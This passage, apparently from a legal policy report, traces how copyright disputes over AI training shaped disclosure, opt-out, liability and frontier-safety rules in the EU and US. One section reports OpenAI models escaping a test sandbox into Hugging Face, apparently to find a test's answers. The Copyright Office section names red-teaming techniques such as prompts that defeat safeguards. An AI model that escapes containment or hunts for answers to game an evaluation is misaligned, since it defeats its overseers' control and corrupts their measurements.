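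That last condition has already helped decide a case. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of images for AI training, after it copied one of his pictures from a photo agency's site. The agency's terms stated in ordinary German or English prose that automated copying was prohibited. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court rejected the claim, partly because software in 2021 could not be expected to understand such a sentence. Even an opt-out that software can read works only if developers respect it. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's software requested pages from its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped.

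Record-keeping has developed through these cases without anyone writing a rule. In both Bartz and Kadrey, the plaintiffs spent much of their effort finding out which files the company had downloaded and from where. After Judge Alsup's ruling in Bartz, the origin of a copy could make a difference of $3,000 a book, so a developer without good records to prove that it paid may have to settle.

| Device | Dispute behind it | What it does so far | Who has to follow it |
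|---|---|---|---|
| **Records of where data came from** | Authors against Anthropic and Meta over pirated books | Helps a developer to prove that it obtained its copies lawfully; no ruling here requires it | Nobody directly, though poor records make a lawsuit riskier |
| **Opt-out** | Publishers against researchers and technology companies over the EU's 2019 directive; Kneschke against LAION | Lets owners refuse data mining if they do so in machine-readable form | Anyone relying on the EU's general mining exception |
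| **License** | Record labels against Suno and Udio; news publishers against AI developers | Exchanges payment for permission, sometimes with limits on downloads | The companies that sign |
| **Output filter** | Music publishers against Anthropic; GEMA against OpenAI | Stops a model from reprinting lyrics, with a way to report failures | Anthropic, for the publishers' songs; other developers filter voluntarily or to avoid liability |
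| **Consent to replicas** | The actors' strike of 2023 and the video game strike of 2024–25 | Requires specific permission for a replica, and pay; game performers can suspend consent during a strike | Studios and game companies that signed the contracts |
| **Disclosure** | The writers' strike of 2023 | Requires a studio to tell writers when material it gives them came from AI | Studios that signed the contract; they owe no such notice to audiences |

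## Which of these rules now apply to AI in general?

Anthropic's promise to filter song lyrics binds only Anthropic, and the actors' rules on digital replicas bind only the studios that signed them. Several other rules from the creative industries' disputes now apply to AI developers whatever their models are for. Lawmakers or judges adapted some of them from copyright law. Others resemble copyright rules but developed independently from an older body of law, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

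### Disclosure and copyright policies

Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had two copyright duties, even if its customers use the model to plan hospital shifts. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the company to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect copyright holders' opt-outs. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but not from these duties. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

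Lobbying by creators very probably put both duties in the AI Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained neither. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, groups representing authors, publishers and musicians pressed for openness about training. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a public summary of training data "protected under copyright law". The final Act widened this to all training content, but its preamble still gives copyright holders as an example of people the summary should help.

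The best alternative explanation is that the duty to disclose came from engineering. Researchers had proposed standard datasheets for AI datasets in 2018, and the 2021 proposal would already have required developers of high-risk systems to describe their training data in technical files for regulators. This can explain the confidential documentation that Article 53 also requires, but it can't explain the copyright policy and only weakly explains the public summary.

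The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider must name the large public datasets it used and state whether it used licensed data, its own users' data or machine-generated data. It must also list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each, though smaller companies can list fewer domains. If a developer had scraped Tom's travel blog, Maya might learn that it had taken material from the hosting company's domain, but not that it had copied her photograph. Kochetkov notes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) that copyright owners cannot inspect a training collection themselves, so the summary is their only routine source of information. Kochetkov coded forty laws, rulings and policy documents and found none that gives developers a general duty to credit authors for work used in training.

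The template also asks how the provider kept illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, out of its training data. These answers, together with those on user data, could help regulators who do not deal with copyright, but it is too early to know whether they will use them. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

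The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, spells out the copyright policy in a separate chapter. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when they collect data from the web, and to skip sites that European courts or authorities have found to be persistent commercial infringers. They also agree to obey opt-out signals, reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and name a contact for complaints from copyright owners. The first draft, from November 2024, already had a measure similar to the promise to avoid pirate sites, so that promise probably wasn't a response to the Bartz ruling, which came out less than three weeks before the final Code.

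The complaints procedure more closely resembles notice-and-takedown, since a copyright owner reports a problem to a designated contact and the company must deal with it. But the resemblance is mostly in form, because the Code sets no deadline for removing anything and grants no immunity in return. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Code's chapter on safety, and Meta signed none of it. A company can thus accept the Code's safety commitments for the most capable models and decline its copyright commitments, although Article 53 still applies to it.

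California's AB 2013 is a much weaker example of a rule that grew out of the copyright disputes. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation on twelve points about their training data. These include whether the data contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Most of the others cover different matters, such as personal information, synthetic data and dates of collection. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, presented it mainly as a way to build consumers' confidence in AI. Copyright owners can use the disclosures, but a consumer protection law might well have required the same ones even if no author had ever sued.

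AB 2013 applies to AI in general, but it exempts defense systems available only to federal agencies and systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft, which are some of the uses where failure would be worst. xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

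### Opt-outs

Websites usually refuse AI training through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, before any copyright rule on the subject existed, and search engines followed it voluntarily. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive gave legal force to machine-readable refusals of data mining, and the Code of Practice commits its signatories to obeying robots.txt in particular.

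Robots.txt is a crude tool because its instructions apply to particular programs and barely cover what those programs may do with the pages. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in a training set has to know the name of each company's training crawler and block it separately. It also can't block crawlers from copies of its articles on other people's sites. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to develop a common vocabulary for permitting some uses and refusing others. A patients' forum that objected to AI training on privacy grounds could use the same vocabulary, although the directive gives legal force only to refusals by copyright owners.

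American law currently gives robots.txt much less weight. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, alleged that OpenAI encouraged websites to use the file and later reconfigured its own crawler to ignore it, violating the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical barriers. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) on Barry Sookman's blog, Judge Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which asks people to stay off a lawn but doesn't stop them. Ziff Davis tried to amend the claim, and three days later Stein held that the amendment would be futile because a crawler has to be set up to obey the file before the file has any effect.

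European data protection rules have let people object to some uses of their personal data since 1995, and in 2025 Meta offered its European users a form for refusing AI training on their public posts. The form serves much the same purpose as a copyright opt-out, but it comes from data protection law.

### Liability for what users do

AI companies began using the Supreme Court's Cox ruling, which limits contributory copyright liability to companies that intend infringement, almost as soon as the Court issued it. The ruling cast doubt on a contributory claim that authors suing Meta had won permission to add that same day (Ritti and Whitford, *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, 2026). In July, the image-generation company Midjourney asked for judgment on a similar claim by Disney, copying a tactic that had worked for OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the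 World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). Midjourney argued that an online service is not liable merely because some people misuse it, and that the studios had not alleged any active encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026).

Lawyers expect a developer's own conduct to matter more from now on. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), Arnold & Porter advises that because general-purpose AI tools have substantial lawful uses, a claim will usually depend on how the company designed and marketed its product and what its staff wrote to one another. Developers therefore have good reason not to advertise infringing uses but little reason to look for them, since under *Cox* knowledge alone does not create contributory liability.

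Plaintiffs have responded by choosing narrower targets. The writers suing Nvidia challenged only a few scripts in its toolkit for building language models, not the whole toolkit, which clearly has lawful uses. Those scripts allegedly did nothing except download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the judge had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. The judge did dismiss a vicarious liability claim, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Nvidia could control its customers or that it profited directly from their infringement (Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026)). If other courts also examine products one component at a time, a developer won't be able to rely on a model's many lawful uses to defend a specialized tool that it ships with the model.

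After giving up its claim over ChatGPT's users, the New York Times proposed to argue instead that Microsoft had built a computing platform "exclusively for OpenAI" and so had tailored it to OpenAI's own infringement (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026)). Stein refused because the newspaper had not shown good cause for changing its complaint so late. The theory is still open, and companies that build data centers for a single AI developer have reason to keep track of it. Stein also left Ziff Davis free to revive its stayed claims over newer models, including GPT-5, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

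One early decision is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling in Cox. The photography company Michael Grecco Productions alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 of its takedown notices. Six days after the Cox ruling, a California judge let the contributory claim proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes this to mean that ignoring notice of specific works may still create liability. But a company that ignores a notice has neither encouraged infringement nor designed its service for it, and the Court left open only those two routes to contributory liability. Twitter also hosted the pictures, so Grecco's other claims may be stronger.

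Outside copyright, courts and lawmakers are using other legal tools. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Foreseeability and duty are ordinary questions in a negligence case, and lawyers would argue about them even without Cox. Florida's attorney general has asked for a statute imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

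Hacking law raises a similar question about who is responsible. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the federal hacking statute punishes, though Techdirt notes that the person can be hard to identify. Judge Whyte faced a similar problem in the Netcom case, where computers copied subscribers' posts automatically. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a different statute, and the question arises whenever a machine acts without detailed instructions.

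The White House's legislative framework comes closest to a general version of Cox. It asks Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which would cover injuries and crimes as well as copyright. But the White House published it on March 20, 2026, five days before the Court ruled, so it can't have come from the ruling. It has more in common with Section 230, which has protected online services from claims over other people's posts for thirty years.

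### Locks, scrapers and safety tests

Copyright's influence is much more direct where the DMCA itself applies to AI. Section 1201 bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and supplying tools for doing so. Film studios and record labels wanted it to protect discs and downloads. But it covers any copyrighted work, including software, so manufacturers soon tried to apply it to ordinary products. In 2004 appeals courts rejected attempts to use it against companies selling compatible garage door remotes and printer cartridge chips.

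Website owners now use Section 1201 against scrapers. Part of the appeal, according to *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, is that plaintiffs may be able to sue without registering their copyrights and can target the companies that sell scraping tools. Cox has probably made the section even more attractive. Record labels have accused Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, of breaking YouTube's protections. When Yout cited Cox, the labels' trade association replied that the ruling concerns a judge-made form of liability, while its claims rest on a statute (Complete Music Update, 2026).

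Two lawsuits against one small company, SerpApi, show how unsettled the law is. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google, disguised as ordinary users, and sells the results to customers including Nvidia and Perplexity, an AI search company. Google sued in December 2025, accusing SerpApi of bypassing SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. In July 2026 a California judge permanently dismissed the claims over search results that contain no copyrighted material (PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*). She dismissed the rest of the case on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

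Reddit, whose users' posts appear in Google's results, has done better in New York with a claim about the same system. The court let most of its Section 1201 case proceed against both SerpApi and Perplexity, which allegedly used the tool to feed Reddit posts to its AI. The defendants argued that SearchGuard does not control access, because anybody can read the results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents and keep out strangers. The cases differed mainly in their detail about licenses. Google had said only that it had licenses, while Reddit described terms that required Google to protect Reddit's content.

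Reddit could sue even though its users own the copyright in most of what they write, because a companion provision, Section 1203, lets "any person injured" by a violation bring a claim. The judge also gave weight to Reddit's delete button, which helps people write frankly about matters such as addiction and mental health, and which scraping undermines. Here a statute about copying protects an interest in privacy. Techdirt objects that suits like Reddit's put toll booths on the open web, which are aimed at AI companies but block everyone else too. The rulings do push website owners toward such barriers. If Stein and the New York judge are both right, Section 1201 doesn't help a site that only asks crawlers to stay away, but it may help one that puts up a barrier.

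Music and video owners are pursuing AI developers in the same way. In August 2026 a judge allowed record labels to add a Section 1201 claim against Suno for allegedly bypassing YouTube's "rolling cipher" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026)). YouTube creators have also sued Apple under the DMCA for allegedly scraping millions of videos to train AI, and Apple argues that they chose the wrong part of the law (Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*).

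Section 1201 also worried people who test AI models for dangerous or discriminatory behavior. They often try to get around a model's safeguards, and the software is copyrighted, so they feared a developer could threaten them with the DMCA. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one covering tests of AI "trustworthiness". Existing protections for security research were too narrow, because a model that produces racist text or fake nude images doesn't necessarily have a security flaw. The Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics asked that the exemption cover more than security and safety (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024)).

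The Office refused. Shira Perlmutter, who then headed it, agreed that trustworthy AI mattered but said that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. She added that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the reasoning was good news for testers because the Office concluded that three common techniques do not in themselves violate the section: writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast someone can send requests.

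That interpretation should deter some threats, but it protects researchers less than an exemption would. Someone who breaks encryption to examine a model for bias may still violate Section 1201 and, separately, the federal hacking statute. A company can also close a tester's account, which no copyright exemption would prevent.

The copyright statute itself governs the testing, so no other explanation is plausible here. The same thing has happened in medicine. In the current rulemaking, which covers exemptions for 2027 to 2030, the Copyright Office intends to renew every existing exemption without a full review except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents contested (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)). The Office will therefore help decide who may repair hospital equipment, under a law that Congress passed in 1998 with films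 and music in mind.

### Chat logs as evidence

The newspapers' suit against OpenAI also affected ChatGPT users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because it might show the model reproducing articles. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises, but in June a judge refused to overturn it, as Law360 reported. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the dispute over existing ones continued. In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

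Wang was applying ordinary American rules of evidence, under which anyone in a lawsuit must keep relevant records. A person injured after following a chatbot's advice could ask for the same kind of order without needing the newspapers' case as a precedent. Court orders already overrode companies' promises to delete data, and the case made the public aware of this.

It did not change any privacy statute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by suggesting that conversations with an AI should have legal protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would come from Congress or the courts, and it could also keep injured people from getting the logs they need to prove their claims.

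### Governments that left copyright to the courts

The US government has mostly declined to write copyright rules for AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify conflicting ones. In its March 2026 framework, the administration said it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledged that others disagree, and asked Congress not to interfere while the courts decide. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. The administration has since told the court in the OpenAI litigation that it supports the company on training.

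Two lawyers at Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney argued in Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* (2026) that the order clears the way for copyright to become the main law regulating AI. Copyright is already federal law, and plaintiffs can win large damages without proving harm and multiply them through class actions. The lawyers are right that few other American laws currently put so much money at risk. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and AB 2013 is still in force. The lawyers also treat it as settled that pirated copies destroy a fair use defense, although Judge Chhabria had excused Meta's downloads from pirate libraries seven months earlier. Most importantly, copyright law would not stop a developer that had licensed every book it used from releasing a model that gave lethal medical advice.

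The British government came closer to legislating. In December 2024 it proposed to allow commercial data mining unless the copyright owner opted out, much as the EU does. Musicians and writers campaigned against the plan, and only 3 percent of respondents to the government's online survey supported it, while 88 percent wanted licenses in every case. In its March 2026 report the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law until it had better evidence. Because respondents chose themselves, the survey is a better guide to how well organized the creative industries were than to public opinion.

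### Should copyright carry this load?

Copyright has often dealt with new technology before other law did. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) lists piano rolls, cable television, video recorders and file sharing as examples. Creators' groups mostly think copyright can do this again for AI. At a discussion Axios held on the day of the Cox ruling, Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, accepted that fair use has to be worked out case by case. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a group that usually speaks for internet users, supported leaving the matter to the courts because copyright has "a really strong framework" for protecting artists. The creators' groups' best argument is that copyright already exists, creators can enforce it without waiting for Congress, and it has produced a $1.5 billion payment and several licenses in little more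 than a year.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks creators have a legitimate grievance but the wrong remedy. It argues that stronger copyright won't protect anyone's job from automation, and that expensive licenses would leave AI to wealthy companies. The second point has considerable support. Anthropic could afford its settlement, while Ross Intelligence closed because of the cost of being sued, years before a court decided that it had infringed. EFF wrongly expected the appeals court to reverse the Ross decision. On jobs, EFF is right that license fees go to the copyright owner, which is often a publisher or record label rather than the person whose work an AI model might replace.

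Hwang and Levine's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (2025) objects on grounds of national security. It argues that damages could bankrupt American developers and drive them to countries with looser rules, such as Japan, Singapore and Israel, while the Chinese government helps its companies to get data. Hwang and Levine think licensing everything in a training set would be practically impossible, because a developer would need to find millions of owners, persuade them to accept a price and work out what each contribution was worth. They want the courts, or else Congress, to declare training on publicly available data lawful.

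Licensing is a serious problem for text from the open web, where most authors have no agent and have never registered anything. The threat of bankruptcy has turned out to be narrower than Hwang and Levine suggested. Anthropic's enormous exposure came from keeping pirated books, so a developer could avoid most of that risk by buying its copies. The risk would return if an appeals court adopted Chhabria's view of market harm. In their comparison with China, Hwang and Levine report that Chinese rules require public AI services to respect intellectual property but exempt models for research and industry, and that DeepSeek used a pirate library anyway. The Chinese advantage they describe therefore comes partly from weak enforcement, which American courts could not copy by changing the fair use doctrine.

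Dai and colleagues think both free use and strong individual rights would fail. If developers pay nothing, people have less reason to write. If each author negotiates alone, a dominant AI company can pay too little. In their economic model, it underpays the most original authors by the widest margin because it values typical material. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for everyone and divide the money according to what each person contributed. The proof assumes that the intermediary has all the information it needs and always acts in creators' interests, which collecting societies do not always do.

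The White House's suggestion about collective bargaining would remove one legal obstacle to such a body in the United States. According to Kochetkov, British authors' and publishers' organizations are already developing a collective license for AI training. Developers will buy it only if they think it costs less than the risk of a lawsuit, unless a court or Parliament decides that British law requires them to have a license.

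## Where do the rules for high-stakes AI come from?

Lawmakers, regulators and judges have begun to write separate rules for high-stakes AI, and they have usually left evidence of their sources. If copyright disputes over songs and novels are setting the rules for all AI, copyright should appear often in that evidence.

### The most capable models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than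 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state confidential summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

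The origins of SB 53 are unusually easy to trace. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. They gave it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The legislature's findings credit their work, and one finding repeats a principle from it word for word. Major developers were also already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which the findings describe as an industry best practice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks.

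Bommasani and colleagues drew lessons from the early internet, tobacco, the energy industry, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Copyright is not among their case studies, and even the internet one concerns security. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Researchers had long known of such weaknesses, but the government dealt with incidents one at a time until the insecure designs were too widespread to replace. The group took path dependence very seriously but did not treat copyright as an example of it. They probably did not omit it out of ignorance, since Pamela Samuelson, the copyright scholar who had attacked the White Paper, reviewed a draft.

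SB 53 has two apparent links to copyright law, both weak. A frontier developer must give the public a way to contact it, as a host must under Section 512, but it has no duty to act on what people send. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) opens with California's training data law, AB 2013, only as background on existing law. Bommasani and colleagues listed data acquisition among the subjects the public knows too little about, but SB 53 requires no disclosure about it.

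The legislature also left out some of what the experts wanted. The experts recommended outside evaluation, and an early draft of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The final law only requires them to describe how they use outside assessors.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature had passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according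 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If one early rule is setting the pattern for the most capable models in America, it is much more likely to be SB 53 than Section 512.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers models that the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories write a safety framework, assess specified dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must usually bring in independent evaluators. The basic duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, and the safety framework comes from the same voluntary practice that California relied on.

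The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents probably have a different origin, in earlier EU law. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also use 2, 10 and 15 days, depending on the harm, and so does the EU's 2017 law on medical devices. Because both laws come from the EU, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

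### Near misses and outside checks

SB 53 may not have covered one early incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with their usual safeguards off. The models broke out of the isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

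The state could argue that the statute applies, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The exclusion is for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. But the state would have to show that the models used deception and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

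Older safety rules deal with near misses more directly. Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if no one is hurt. Under federal rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, employers must investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, and start within 48 hours. A similar rule for AI would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack.

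In finance, the closest equivalent to a frontier framework is the "living will", in which a large bank explains how it could fail without bringing down others. The bank writes the plan, but regulators can reject it and then impose stricter limits on the bank. SB 53 gives California no power to reject a framework, so a company can limit what it must comply with by promising little. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly SB 53, when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026).

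Cybersecurity has probably had the most influence on the details of these rules. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required companies to report serious breaches within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. But the RAISE bill had this deadline before lawmakers put that regulator in charge, and SB 1047 had used it too, so the deadline probably came from general cybersecurity practice.

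Researchers seeking further models also tend to look outside copyright. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) recommend drawing on climate policy, financial regulation and public health, where a small failure can spread unpredictably through connected systems. They criticize the EU for defining systemic risk by its "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The same criticism applies to SB 53, which also covers only foreseeable risks.

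### A training data case that could affect safety laws

The creative industries' disputes might still influence these laws through the courts. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed the March ruling that left AB 2013 in force. It argues that making a company describe its training data is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the risk to other laws depends on which test the Ninth Circuit applies. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial judge used an intermediate test, and California wants a lenient one. A broad ruling for the company could threaten the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

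Sokhansanj, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, likewise sees the suit as a preview of arguments against future transparency rules. SpaceXAI's other arguments, that the law destroys trade secrets and is too vague, would do less damage elsewhere. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer supporting California, expects the state to win. In its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected the appeals court's opinion in the second half of 2026.

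A rule about training data could plausibly shape rules about catastrophic risk in this way, but copyright would play only a small part. AB 2013's sponsor presented the bill mainly as consumer protection, and the First Amendment test comes from cases about advertising and product warnings. The dispute over chatbot training data would set the precedent only because it reached the appeals court first.

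### Medicine, vehicles and other high-risk uses

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come from product safety law. The preamble says they should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU measures from 2008 that governs how manufacturers show that goods such as toys and machinery are safe. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and security. The provider must then assess whether the system meets the rules, sometimes with an outside body, attach the CE mark used on European products, and keep monitoring the system after sale.

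An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act mostly leaves the regulation of AI in cars and aircraft to existing vehicle and aviation law.

In the United States, older statutes apply to the new technology. The Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software under a 1976 law on medical devices, which Congress passed after a contraceptive device had injured thousands of women. The agency has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. Most reached the market because the manufacturer showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which might itself have relied on an earlier one. Early decisions about devices have therefore shaped later ones much more clearly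 than copyright has shaped the rules for medicine. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a manufacturer's planned software updates in advance.

A 1966 law requires carmakers to certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls. Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

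In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) thinks regulators have chosen the wrong kind of rules for generative AI. Abiri sees the technology as the successor to search engines and social media, and prefers the EU's Digital Services Act to its AI Act as a model. That would give a larger role to a law partly descended from Section 512. But Abiri is writing about public debate, and accepts that risk regulation works well for preventing crises in areas such as national security and public health.

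### Lawsuits over product design

Section 230 generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. A claim about a product's design can avoid that protection because it concerns what the company built. In 2017, three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin after one of them opened a Snapchat feature that displayed their speed. Their parents argued that Snap knew users believed the app rewarded them for passing 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed in 2021 because Snap could have made the feature safer without removing or editing anything users had posted.

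Plaintiffs used similar reasoning against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the verdicts could influence thousands of similar claims.

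Chatbot makers have a weaker Section 230 defense because the company's own model writes the answers. Plaintiffs still emphasize design, because this lets them use product liability law and avoid arguing that words alone caused the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

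States now make the same argument. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. The suit makes ten claims, including two for product liability, two for negligence and four for deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The attorney general also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

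Some private suits go further. One accuses OpenAI of in effect practicing psychotherapy without a license, through a design that imitated a therapist's empathy. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, calls the theories in such cases untested. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges in another suit that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, and that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing about his account. Her claims are for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. Her report resembles an ignored takedown notice, but in negligence cases a warning has always been evidence that the defendant could foresee the harm.

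These suits belong to the line of cases that began with the mislabeled belladonna and continued with Buick's wooden wheel. They may also show the effects of delay better than the copyright cases do. Wilf-Townsend argues that slow copyright litigation has helped AI developers, because judges hesitate to upset an industry that has grown so large while the cases were pending. In health care, delay may instead keep hospitals and companies from using AI at all, because it leaves liability uncertain.

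### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

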